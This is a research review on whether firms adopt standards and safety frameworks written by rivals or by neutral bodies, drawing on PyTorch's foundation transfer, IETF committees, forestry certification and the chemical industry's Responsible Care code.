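Menon and Pfeffer propose status and scarcity as two reasons for the preference for competitors' ideas. A manager who praises a colleague's idea may be helping that colleague win the next promotion, but an employee of another company isn't competing for the same job. Competitors' ideas also seem scarcer because managers see only the final version of them, while they see a colleague's work when it is still unfinished. Fresh Choice learned about Zoopa's waste after buying the company, whereas one Xerox executive called the internal project an "ugly baby".

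The scarcity explanation should apply less to a safety framework that anyone can download for almost nothing. Competitors can inspect its gaps as easily as its strengths. A company might be more excited by a rival's secret testing method than by the rival's published policy, even if the policy is more useful.

Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, examined the status explanation more directly. Participants expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's knowledge than an external rival's, and so valued the internal rival's knowledge less. According to Chicago Booth's summary, MBA students wrote about rivals and said how much time and money they would spend learning from them. The more a colleague threatened them, the more they avoided the colleague's ideas, but they were more eager to learn from more threatening outside competitors.

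The researchers then asked some participants to write a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves. The exercise made these participants feel secure, which made them more open to a colleague's ideas. It also made them less eager to seek ideas from outside, because learning from a competitor seemed less urgent.

Recent experiments support the claim about status inside a company. Johnson and Lucas (2025) report in *Why Some Managers Stifle Good Ideas* that when a manager endorses a subordinate's proposal, the subordinate gains more recognition than the manager if it succeeds, but the manager loses more status if it fails. A follow-up in Harvard Business Review, *Why Managers Stifle Good Ideas* (2026), suggests having managers judge ideas without knowing who proposed them. These experiments involve colleagues of different ranks, so they don't test whether managers would welcome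 the same idea from a competitor.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies can be reconciled because they compare a competitor with different alternatives. Menon and her colleagues found that ideas from a competitor were received better than ideas from a colleague. Hussinger and Wastyn found that they were received worse than ideas from suppliers, customers and research institutions, though not by a clear margin. Both sets of results would fit managers who liked a university's ideas best, a competitor's next and a colleague's least. Choosing between a rival's framework and a neutral body's is closer to Hussinger and Wastyn's comparison. The Menon studies are more relevant to whether a company would rather adopt a rival's framework than one its own staff had drafted.

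The peace-plan experiments are harder to fit into this ranking, because participants preferred their own side's proposal to the opponent's. But participants were not competing with their own government, as colleagues compete for a promotion. A company's employees may likewise be proud of its official framework but dislike a draft from another department.

The studies also measured the reactions of people in different positions. The students in Menon and Pfeffer's study played an executive rewarding a manager who had found something useful. The German companies reported resistance from anywhere in the firm, including employees whose own work a competitor's idea might replace. Birch's chief executive could decide to use Alder's procedure, and its braking engineers could then spend a year finding fault with it. Birch would have adopted the framework in name, but its engineers would decide how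 much of it to put into practice.

Hong, Venkataramani and Yang (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Endorsing External Ideas*, offer another way to reconcile the two literatures. They found that managers were more receptive to an outside idea when they feared being outcompeted, and less receptive when they feared the idea wouldn't fit the company's existing systems. The worry about fit tended to be stronger.

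That worry would apply to a committee's framework as much as to a rival's. If Birch has built its tests around its own sensors, it will have trouble with any outside framework that assumes different ones. But fear of being outcompeted makes Birch more likely to adopt a rival's framework than a committee's, because a committee won't take its customers. A rival's safety framework creates this fear only if customers or regulators reward safety. Fresh Choice could see that diners liked Zoopa's restaurants, but few robot buyers will notice a better stopping procedure.

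It is less clear how a company's success affects its openness. Hussinger and Wastyn found the most resistance to competitors' knowledge in profitable companies, and Menon and colleagues found that people who felt secure were less eager to learn from outsiders. These results suggest that market leaders would be the slowest to adopt a rival's framework, but in the German data the profitable companies used competitors' knowledge more often. Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007) also found that affirming people's personal integrity made them more willing to compromise in negotiations, but only when they had their partisan identity in mind. Feeling secure may make people less likely to seek out a competitor's ideas but more willing to accept a competitor's proposal once they receive it.

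### Learning from a rival without crediting it

People may also learn from a rival in private but refuse to credit it in public, which would lead to unattributed copying. The clearest example is Fresh Choice, which used Zoopa's design and training materials in restaurants under its own name while the two companies were competitors. After buying Zoopa, Fresh Choice planned to open restaurants under the Zoopa name in Texas, but a Zoopa manager complained, "it is the name, not the concept that is moving". The German survey also fits this explanation, since companies used competitors' knowledge even where they reported resistance. However, Fresh Choice had an ordinary commercial reason to keep its own brand, and the German data don't show whether companies hid their sources.

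Menon and Pfeffer's hotel survey suggests the opposite. The students knew where each manager's idea had come from, and they rewarded the manager who had learned from the competitor. According to Chicago Booth's summary, people see such learning as benchmarking, or stealing a competitor's thunder, rather than as copying. A manager who expects a larger bonus for learning from a competitor has no reason to hide it from the boss. Xerox's interest in Impresse also went well beyond secret imitation, since Xerox was considering a partnership.

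These results don't rule out a narrower hypothesis, that a company's willingness to adopt a rival's idea depends on who will learn where it came from. Birch's managers might tell each other that they took a procedure from Alder, but still object to putting Alder's name on a document that customers will read. None of these studies varied whether customers or regulators would learn the source of an idea.

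An experiment could test whether companies avoid a rival's text because they would be embarrassed to admit using it. It would tell some companies that they will have to name their source and others that they won't. Suppose that 60% of the companies that don't have to name their source would use the text, whether a rival or a neutral body wrote it. Of those that do, 50% would use the neutral body's text and 30% the rival's. The gap of 20 percentage points would then appear only when companies have to name their source, as the hypothesis predicts. If the gap were 20 points in both groups, companies would be reacting to the text's origin rather than to the embarrassment of admitting it.

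### From individual opinions to company rules

Even a reliable effect on people's ratings might not change a company's decision. In the worked example, Birch got 6 from Alder's text at *p* = 4 and 5 from having no common framework. If its managers' dislike of Alder took another 0.5 off the text's value to them, Birch would still adopt it, but if the dislike took off 1.5, Birch would refuse. If the text were worth 9 to Birch, it would adopt it in either case. The same prejudice can therefore change the decision when the business case is close but not when it is strong. A company's lawyers, engineers and directors may also correct each other's prejudices, or share them.

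Most of these studies are also about ideas, which are easier to accept than rules. Managers can use part of an idea, change it, and drop it when it stops working. Fresh Choice started selling pizza without giving Zoopa a say over its menu. A company that adopts a rival's framework may have to follow the whole text, let outsiders check whether it complies, and accept the rival's amendments. Managers who are happy to learn from a competitor may be much less willing to take instructions from one, so the Menon studies may overstate how readily companies would adopt each other's frameworks.

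Peace plans are more like safety frameworks in that both sides would have to live with the terms. But Israelis and Palestinians have far deeper reasons to distrust each other than engineers at two robot companies, who may have studied together and may later work for the other company.

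## Statistical studies of standards bodies and software foundations

Software projects and standards bodies keep public records of who contributed what and when. These records show how companies spent their engineers' time. In one case, a company gave up control of a widely used product while the product, its license and its technical leaders stayed the same.

### PyTorch before and after Meta gave up control

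Meta's engineers wrote PyTorch, free software for building and training the neural networks behind most modern AI. In September 2022, Meta handed it to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees shared software projects. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) listed AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as members of the governing board alongside Meta.

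*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) treats Meta's 2022 transfer of control over PyTorch as a natural experiment. The transfer changed who decided the project's direction but not what other companies could do with the software, because the license already let anyone use, change and redistribute it. Until 2022, Meta could set the direction alone. Afterwards, a board of several companies voted on strategy, while the original maintainers still ran the project day to day, so most of the people writing the software stayed the same. The handover was also incomplete, because as late as July 2024 only Meta employees could give final approval to code changes.

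Yue and Nagle collected the public record of code changes from April 2020 to September 2023 and worked out contributors' employers from their email addresses and online profiles. Of the 4,138 contributors, 1,402 had worked for Meta and 569 for other companies. Some of the other companies are complementors, such as Intel and AMD, which make chips that run PyTorch. The rest are users, such as Microsoft's cloud business and the app developer Hugging Face, which build services on PyTorch. Contributors with no known company, including university staff, served as one comparison group.

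Meta and the Linux Foundation had discussed the transfer privately for more than two years. They agreed in principle in spring 2022, and around then they recruited a handful of other organizations. Yue and Nagle therefore treat April to September 2022 as a transition and compare the months before it with the months after. Their estimate for chip makers is a difference in differences:

(chip makers after − chip makers before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

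The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally. Their regression coefficients imply the following shares of each group's contributors who changed any code in an average month:

| Contributors | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Cloud providers and app developers | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

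Chip makers' participation roughly doubled after the transfer. Yue and Nagle report a 47% increase, but they divided by the level after the transfer instead of the level before it. Chip makers gained about 11.5 percentage points relative to users and about 9.4 points relative to contributors with no known company. Both differences are statistically significant.

Users became slightly less active, but the change isn't significant once Yue and Nagle allow for differences between individual contributors and months. When they combine users with chip makers, the increase after the transfer is no longer significant. A study that grouped all outside companies together could therefore have missed the effect of neutral stewardship.

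Meta's participation in PyTorch rose during the transition and then fell back to about its earlier average. It had been climbing for some time, so the size of the drop depends on how far back the comparison starts. Compared with only the year before the transition, the decline is significant. Many of Meta's experienced contributors made their last change just before the announcement. But Meta chose to transfer PyTorch, and may have done so because it already planned to spend less on it.

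The project gained very few active contributors overall. Meta had supplied more than 70% of all code changes since the public release. At a 70% share, a 10% cut in its output would cancel an increase of almost a quarter in everyone else's.

### Why chip makers responded and users did not

Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to hold-up, which occurs when one company makes an investment that pays off only if another company later cooperates. A chip maker has to write code to connect its chips to PyTorch, and that work would be wasted if Meta dropped support for them. An app developer depends only on PyTorch's general interface, which Meta was unlikely to change much because everyone used it.

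This complicates the prediction that authorship matters less to companies that make complementary products than to rivals. A battery maker that has to design a new battery around Alder's stopping procedure will worry that Alder might change the procedure the following year. Companies that build testing tools or train auditors around one AI developer's safety rules could be in the same position.

The difference between chip makers and users is also evidence that control mattered, because the Linux Foundation's good name alone should have attracted users too. A seat on the board seems to have mattered less. Microsoft and Amazon had seats from the start and didn't contribute more, and the increase came from chip makers that had no seat at first. Nvidia had a seat and contributed less. Yue and Nagle speculate that Nvidia's dominance in AI chips had already protected it, since PyTorch could hardly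 stop supporting its chips. For the other chip makers, it may have been enough that Meta could no longer decide alone.

The main alternative explanation is that demand for AI chips soared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, at about the same time as PyTorch's change of steward. To test this, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, Google's competing software, which kept the same steward. If demand for AI explained the result, chip makers should have pulled ahead of users there too. They barely did, and the gap between chip makers and users grew by 9.8 points more on PyTorch than on TensorFlow.

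Chip makers do not seem to have been filling in for departing Meta engineers. Yue and Nagle divided the code into 158 areas and compared the six months before the transition with the six months after the announcement. Outside companies tended to do less in the areas where Meta did less, whereas they would have done more there if they had been replacing Meta's engineers.

The timing is harder to explain, because most of the chip makers' increase came during the transition, before the public announcement, when Meta had told only a few organizations. Yet the chip makers that contributed more after the transfer were mainly outside the initial board. Some of them may have heard about the plan early, but they may also have had other reasons to contribute, such as new chips that needed PyTorch support. The comparison with TensorFlow can't rule this out if the companies wanted their new chips to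 work with the more popular software first. The data also cover only one transfer, however many contributors they include.

Meta also chose a project that other companies already supported. According to PyTorch's own account of the move, many companies had already "made foundational investments around it" and some had set up teams to work on it. A foundation that took over an obscure project might not attract anyone. Nagle's laboratory receives funding from the Linux Foundation, though the foundation had no role in the study's design or analysis.

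### What PyTorch shows about direct rivals

Only two of the contributing companies competed directly with Meta in its main businesses. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, competes with Meta for social media users and made eight code changes in three and a half years. Google competes with Meta in advertising and made 1,614 changes, but almost all of them helped PyTorch run on Google's own AI chips. Yue and Nagle therefore count Google as a chip maker.

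The researchers conclude that PyTorch's transfer to a foundation drew in complementors rather than competitors. This describes PyTorch fairly, but two companies are too few to show that competitors don't care about control. Even if ByteDance had doubled its contributions, the total would still have been negligible. We can't tell from the study whether Birch would adopt Alder's framework more readily if a foundation controlled it than if Alder did.

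Google's role shows that one company can be both a rival and a complementor. It maintained software that competed with PyTorch, but it also wanted customers who preferred PyTorch to use its chips. An AI company that rents computers to a competitor could be in a similar position. It might resist the competitor's safety framework as a developer but support it as a supplier, because its customers would need computers that met the framework's security rules.

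Contributing to PyTorch is also different from adopting it. Companies including OpenAI, Tesla and Airbnb used PyTorch, and it became the most popular software of its kind while Meta controlled it. The transfer affected who invested in improving it. The closest parallel for a safety framework would be a rival lending its engineers to write new tests, which is a bigger commitment than signing the framework.

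### A protocol that rivals adopted from its author

The Model Context Protocol shows that direct competitors can adopt a standard before it has a neutral steward. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as an open way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as a company's files or calendar. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025 and Google in April, and Microsoft had added it to products by May. Anthropic remained the steward until December 2025, when it handed the protocol to a neutral body, the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation.

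Network effects explain much of why OpenAI adopted Anthropic's protocol. Without a common protocol, connecting 5 AI models to 20 tools takes 5 × 20 = 100 separate pieces of software. With one, each model and each tool needs a single connection, so 25 are enough. Once developers had written tools for Anthropic's protocol, OpenAI could make its models more useful by supporting it. Refusing would have cut OpenAI's customers off from those tools or made developers do the work twice.

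A rule that requires expensive testing before release has no such reward. If Anthropic follows the rule, OpenAI's models don't become more useful, and OpenAI may even gain by releasing sooner. The protocol is a better guide to how rivals might respond to a shared format for reporting incidents than to how they might respond to a testing rule.

The later transfer may still have mattered. OpenAI helped found the new foundation, which suggests that at least one competitor wanted a say in a standard it already used. Hold-up would explain this, since a company that has built products around a protocol has more to lose from the steward's decisions than one still deciding whether to adopt it.

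### When companies avoid what their competitors choose

Competitors sometimes choose different standards despite network effects. In the late 1990s, makers of 56K modems, which connected home computers to the internet over telephone lines, offered two incompatible designs. Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2005) found that internet service providers were less likely to adopt the design that more of their competitors had adopted, although people in the industry had expected everyone to settle on one.

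A common problem in such studies is that neighboring companies make the same choice because they face the same conditions, not because they influence each other. Shared conditions would make competitors more alike, but Augereau and colleagues found the opposite, so such conditions are an unlikely explanation for their main result. They speculate that providers' wish to differ kept the market divided until a standards body intervened.

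The providers were avoiding the modem a competitor had chosen, regardless of who had designed it. Birch could likewise avoid a committee's framework because Alder had signed it first and was already advertising that. Neutral authorship wouldn't remove this motive, though having every company sign on the same day might. The motive should also be weaker if customers see a framework as a minimum that every robot must meet, because a company gains little by differing on something customers take for granted.

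### Endorsement or picking winners

Standards bodies might increase the use of the technologies they endorse, or they might just endorse technologies that would have succeeded anyway. Rysman and Simcoe (2005), in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, used patent citations to separate the two. Participants in a standards body often have to disclose patents that cover a proposed standard, and later patents cite the earlier ones they build on. Rysman and Simcoe compared the disclosed patents with control patents and examined whether citations rose after disclosure.

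Suppose a typical control patent receives a steady 6 citations a year. A patent covering a proposed standard receives 10 a year before its owner discloses it to the standards body and 12 afterwards. The initial gap of 4 reflects selection, because the standards body had not yet acted. The later increase of 2 is the most that endorsement could have added.

Rysman and Simcoe found evidence of both. Inventors cited the disclosed patents far more often and for much longer than the controls, and disclosure itself was associated with more citations. In the later version of the study, they say that standards bodies increase a technology's significance if one is willing to interpret that association as causal.

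The main reason for doubt is that companies choose when to disclose. If they bring a technology to a standards body just as demand for it is rising, citations would have risen anyway. Citations also measure a technology's influence on later inventors, who may cite a patent because they are trying to avoid using it. A similar test for safety frameworks would compare the use of a company's text before and after a neutral body endorsed it, and look for an increase that began only after the endorsement.

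The choice of standards body creates a second kind of selection. Chiao and colleagues set out the forum-shopping model and tested it on the written rules of standards bodies. Bodies that were friendlier to the companies sponsoring technologies required fewer concessions from those companies and tended to have better standards. Both results fit the model.

These are correlations between features of organizations, so they don't show what would happen if one body changed its rules. For example, a body in an industry with many patents may both cater to patent owners and ask them for less. The link between friendliness and concessions was also weaker where sponsors had little choice of body, as is probably true for an AI company seeking a body to host its safety framework.

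If the same pattern holds for safety frameworks, a simple comparison of neutral bodies would be misleading. Suppose companies take their best frameworks to a lenient association and their doubtful ones to a strict institute. The association's frameworks might be adopted more widely because they were better to begin with, and an observer could wrongly credit the association's leniency, even if the institute's approval did more to increase the adoption of each framework.

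### How commercial conflict slows a committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains many of the technical standards that run the internet. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers, but companies sent more people as the internet became commercial. The share of participants from private organizations grew from about half in 1993 to over 80% in 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) asked whether this shift made the organization slower.

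His sample contains 2,601 draft documents that IETF committees considered between 1993 and 2003. He measured each committee's commercial involvement by the share of email domains on its discussion list that ended in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Comparing more and less commercial committees could mislead because companies may be drawn to technologies that are harder to standardize.

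The IETF also publishes documents that it doesn't endorse, such as reports on experiments and advice on using a standard. They go through the same review, often in the same committee, but nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Simcoe used them to estimate how much longer a commercial committee would take without a conflict. His measure is

(extra days per point of commercial share, official standards) − (extra days per point of commercial share, other documents).

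Each percentage-point increase in the commercial share of an IETF committee was associated with a delay of 7.8 days. That share grew by about 30 points over the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months. An official standard took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for other published documents. The effect was larger for standards close to applications, where technology was changing faster. In one committee, Microsoft and AOL both submitted proposals for instant messaging while competing in the same market.

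In Simcoe's model, some of the delay is useful because committee members improve their proposals in the meantime. The committee waits too long only if members gain privately from having their own proposal win and can't easily compensate the losers. A company might offer compensation by accepting a technical compromise or promising to license its patents on generous terms.

Proposals from academic and nonprofit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or willing to make concessions. A neutral drafter may therefore do little to speed up a committee of rivals, since a university that owns no patents and sells no products has nothing to trade for a company's vote. But the delay may also have occurred because academics chose more ambitious problems or were under less pressure to finish.

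The main threat to Simcoe's estimate is that authors who meet fierce resistance may give up on an official standard and publish the text as information instead. One proposal for looking up the names of nearby computers went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before the IETF published it that way. Simcoe tried to infer authors' original intentions by counting formal words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD", which authors use to say what compliance requires, in the first version of each draft. The basic comparison also leaves out the roughly 40% of drafts that the IETF hadn't published, including any abandoned because of conflict.

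Safety committees may behave differently. Members of an IETF committee were often competing to have their own technology chosen, and the winner could be months ahead in the market. Companies have less to gain over their rivals from a rule on incident reporting, but a company has at least as much to gain from a rule that only its own brakes can meet. Simcoe's results suggest that a safety committee will slow down as more money depends on its decision, even if the technical problem gets no harder.

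### What neutral stewardship gains and costs in time

Companies can wait longer to use a text written in a neutral body than one that is handed over after it is finished. IETF standards took more than two years on average, and users had no agreed standard to adopt in the meantime. Meta's talks with the Linux Foundation also took more than two years, but companies could use PyTorch throughout. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's protocol within about four months of its release, before anyone had negotiated a transfer.

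Publishing a framework first and handing it to a neutral body later can increase total adoption. Suppose that, of ten companies, three would adopt Alder's framework while Alder controls it and seven would adopt a neutral body's. If Alder keeps control for four years, adoption totals 3 × 48 = 144 company-months. If a committee instead takes 25 months, about the IETF average, to write a framework from scratch, the total over the same four years is 7 × 23 = 161. If Alder publishes at once and hands over control after 24 months, the total is 3 × 24 + 7 × 24 = 240.

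The third route depends on Alder continuing to do its share after the transfer. Outside companies were ready to do more for PyTorch, but it still gained little in total because Meta pulled back. A framework that needs constant revision could get worse under a foundation if its original author loses interest before anyone else is ready to maintain it. A foundation with its own staff and budget can make up for this more easily than one that relies on volunteers from its members.

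Rivals might also delay adoption if they expect the transfer. If all three early adopters waited, the total would fall from 240 to 168, only slightly better than the committee's 161. But they have less reason to wait for a new steward than for a new text. Birch would have to redo its procedures if a committee started again, but it could keep the procedures it built around Alder's framework when a foundation took over.

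## Industry codes written by trade associations, campaigners and joint bodies

Trade associations, campaigners and joint bodies have all written codes of conduct for companies whose products or factories can cause harm. These codes resemble safety frameworks more than PyTorch does, because complying with them costs money and much of the benefit goes to other people. Some are more than thirty years old, old enough to show what companies did after joining.

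### Two codes for the same forests

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, describe how leading environmental groups then turned to certification, in which an auditor checks a forest against a set of rules and the owner can label its wood as certified. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) came out of this movement. The paper company Sappi says the FSC dates from 1994 and that its founders included timber users and traders. The FSC has ten worldwide principles, which regional groups turn into detailed rules. Its founders designed the voting system so that no single interest would dominate.

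The American Forest & Paper Association, a timber industry group whose members held about 90% of the country's industrial timberland, drafted its own principles in early 1994, and its board adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) that October. According to the association's slide presentation *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999), it made the code a condition of membership in 1996 and expelled 15 companies, and another 10 resigned, citing SFI as a reason. By January 2000, companies had enrolled 57.5 million acres, or about 23 million hectares.

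Enrolling committed a company to little that anyone could check. At first, companies followed the guidelines on an honor system, according to Kim and Carlton's *Timber Industry Goes to Battle Over Rival Seals for 'Green' Wood* (2001). The association introduced optional outside audits in 1998, which covered only about 1% of the enrolled land in the first year. *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, Sampson's sympathetic account of SFI's first seven years, puts the audited share at about three-quarters by the end of 2002. Nearly all the association's members had nominally adopted the code within two years, but it took about seven years for audits to cover most of the land.

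| Year | Land certified to SFI by outside auditors (million hectares) |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.3 |
| 2002 | 34 |
| 2014 | 100 |
| 2024 | 150 |
| 2025 | 140 |

The first two figures are Sampson's, and the others come from SFI's own 2014 and 2024 progress reports and its *Promote Responsible Forestry & Sourcing*. About four-fifths of the land is now in Canada. PEFC (2025), an international body that endorses national forestry schemes, counted 116 million hectares there and 29 million in the United States.

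The FSC certifies more forest than the SFI worldwide but less in North America. FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a global total of 171 million hectares, 7.4% more than a year earlier but less than the total of about 198 million that FSC's *Facts & Figures* (2019) implied for April 2019. Some 66 million hectares of the 2019 total were in North America. The SFI now covers more than twice that area in the United States and Canada.

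### Why American companies chose their association's code

Campaigners directly pressured American timber companies to join the FSC, but most didn't, even though companies in Europe had adopted it widely. Sasser, Prakash and colleagues (2006), in *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, used firm-level data to find out why. They concluded that American companies wanted to keep control over the rules they worked under because their relations with the campaigners were hostile.

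The FSC sells no timber, so it counts as a neutral body. But some of its supporters were also campaigning against the timber companies, so the companies had reason to see it as an opponent's project. They preferred a code from an association of their competitors, where they at least had a vote. Neutrality may not help a body get its code adopted if companies think its supporters want to harm them.

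The two texts also differed in content, which could explain much of the choice. In 2001, according to Kim and Carlton, SFI let companies clear-cut areas averaging 120 acres, while the FSC discouraged clear-cuts larger than 40 acres. SFI did not limit herbicides and other chemicals, while the FSC called for little or no use of them. The average clear-cut on SFI members' land was between 57 and 66 acres each year from 1995 to 1998, so a typical member could meet SFI's limit without changing anything and had a reason to prefer SFI regardless of who wrote it.

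European companies' acceptance of the FSC may suggest that strict rules alone didn't put companies off elsewhere, although the FSC's detailed rules vary by region and buyers' demands may also vary. *Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) follows the contest between the FSC and schemes sponsored by industry or landowners in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. The FSC had a competitor in all five places, so competition alone can't explain why it did better in some than in others.

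Retailers gave timber companies a commercial reason to certify. Around 1999, after a campaign by the Rainforest Action Network, Home Depot agreed to favor FSC wood, and so did its competitor Lowe's. But the FSC had certified far too little forest to supply Home Depot, and shoppers wouldn't pay extra for certified wood. The industry then planned a $25 million advertising campaign for an SFI label. If retailers had accepted only the FSC's label, timber companies would have had to follow the campaigners' rules or lose a large customer. The SFI label gave them a cheaper way to satisfy the same demand.

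### Handing a code to an independent board

The timber association eventually gave up control of SFI. According to Sampson, market research had shown that running the program internally limited its credibility. In 2001 the association handed the rules to a 15-member board drawn equally from conservation groups, the forest industry, and universities and the professions. The board became a legally separate nonprofit in January 2002.

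The association's own members had already joined, so the transfer was probably meant to reassure outsiders, such as retailers and the public. In the economic models, a competitor fears what a rival might do with control of the text, but here the doubts came from people who would never have to follow the rules and only had to decide whether to believe the label. The certified area roughly tripled between 2002 and 2014, but we can't credit the new board with this because audits were already spreading before it took over, and the association had opened the program to non-members in 1998.

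The Marine Stewardship Council used the FSC's approach to certify fisheries. The conservation group WWF started it with Unilever, a consumer-goods company that sold fish, and it later became independent of both. After that, a competing fish seller no longer had to worry about Unilever rewriting the rules. This doesn't show that any competitor had stayed away for that reason, since a seller might also have been waiting for enough certified fish or for customers to ask for the label.

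### Whether competition made the codes more alike

Two codes competing for members might both loosen their rules, or the milder one might tighten to keep its credibility. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, tested this by comparing the written rules of SFI and the FSC's American standard on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016. They separated a code's scope (which issues it addresses) from its prescriptiveness (how firmly it dictates what companies must do). A code that requires a plan for old trees has the same scope as one that forbids cutting them, but is less prescriptive.

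The FSC and SFI codes covered similar issues throughout. Both became more prescriptive, but the FSC's did so faster. In 2010, when both bodies revised their rules, the gap in prescriptiveness widened on 21 issues and narrowed on only three. In 2015 the SFI caught up slightly by tightening its rules on plantations, chemicals and harvesting on tribal land. Judge-Lord and colleagues therefore found neither a race to the bottom nor much convergence.

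SFI was the more demanding code on some subjects, including worker training, research, public education and how logged land looks. Companies might do many of these things anyway, or benefit as an industry if everyone does them. The FSC's extra requirements were mostly ecological and more likely to cost companies money. Each code was most demanding where its sponsors had most to gain, which a single score for strictness would not show.

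SFI also often used language similar to the FSC's without the mandatory thresholds that made the FSC's rules expensive. For example, the FSC protects "High Conservation Value Forests", while SFI has much looser rules for "Forests of Exceptional Conservation Value". A retailer comparing the headings could easily think the codes were equivalent. For the same reason, counting how many of a framework's topics appear in competitors' documents would be a misleading measure of adoption.

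The evidence so far concerns what the codes require on paper. On actual conduct, Sampson reports that trained loggers delivered 94% of the wood that SFI companies bought in about 2002, up from 34% in 1995. That is a large change, but there is no comparison with companies outside the program, and training is something the industry itself wanted.

### Responsible Care and the problem of a shared reputation

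The American chemical industry adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones. Nash studied codes written by American trade associations and found that they appear in industries the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

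Companies that share a reputation have a reason to want their rivals to follow a safety code, even one a competitor drafted. If an accident with one of Alder's robots would frighten customers of its rival Birch, Birch benefits when Alder is careful. But Birch benefits whether or not it is careful itself, so it may sign the code and leave the expensive work to others.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, so uptake among members was complete by definition. Few firms outside the association adopted it. In King and Lenox's data, 130 of about 1,500 chemical firms participated in 1990, and 160 did in 1996. They were mostly large firms, however, and owned about a third of the industry's plants. In many other countries, chemical associations don't require members to adopt Responsible Care, according to *Voluntary Codes*, a book on private governance.

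The code contained over 100 management practices but set no level of performance. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors can punish one another.

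King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. A plant's score was

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

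which they standardized so that they could compare different kinds of plant and average them across a company.

Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement is less certain, because it disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, although this method can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions and improved faster after 1990. Non-members accounted for that acceleration, while members improved no faster than before the code existed.

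Companies chose whether to join, so these comparisons may attribute to the code problems its members already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that influenced a company's decision to join but wouldn't directly affect the plant they were measuring. For instance, local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant might persuade the company to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the program. If the Louisiana plant then polluted more than similar plants outside the program, the pressure in New Jersey would be unlikely to have caused this directly.

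By this method, Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The estimate relies on the assumption that knowledge about cutting pollution doesn't spread between a company's plants, which may not hold. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft, which used fewer plants and a different measure of pollution, did not find that the code reduced pollution either, but its main estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero effect. One plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

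King and Lenox suggest that a code can hide poor performers. Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can tell which of them are serious. When every member displays the same logo, a poor performer looks like a good one. After an accident, a member can also argue that it was following accepted practice. Both benefits are greatest for the companies with the worst records, which fits the finding that dirtier firms were more likely to belong.

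The results for accidents were different. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants, still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses. The same code, with the same author and no outside enforcement, may therefore have reduced accidents but not routine emissions. A likely reason is that an explosion costs the company money and embarrasses the industry, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

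These studies cover only the original version of Responsible Care, so they do not measure how it performed with outside certification. The industry began to require certification in 2002, when it also replaced its codes with a new management system. A spokesman cited those changes in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), when Lenox's findings drew attention.

### A strict code among nuclear operators

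The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards at its own plants, and the institute is the usual counterexample to Responsible Care. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute closely and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. An industry body can therefore write a demanding code and get companies to follow it.

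The institute assessed how plants were performing instead of relying on their own reports. Inspectors from the same industry know what a well-run plant looks like and are hard to fool, but they may go easy on companies that will one day inspect theirs. The institute could get around this by going to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice chose to show the commission its assessments, and in one case the commission ordered a plant to shut down.

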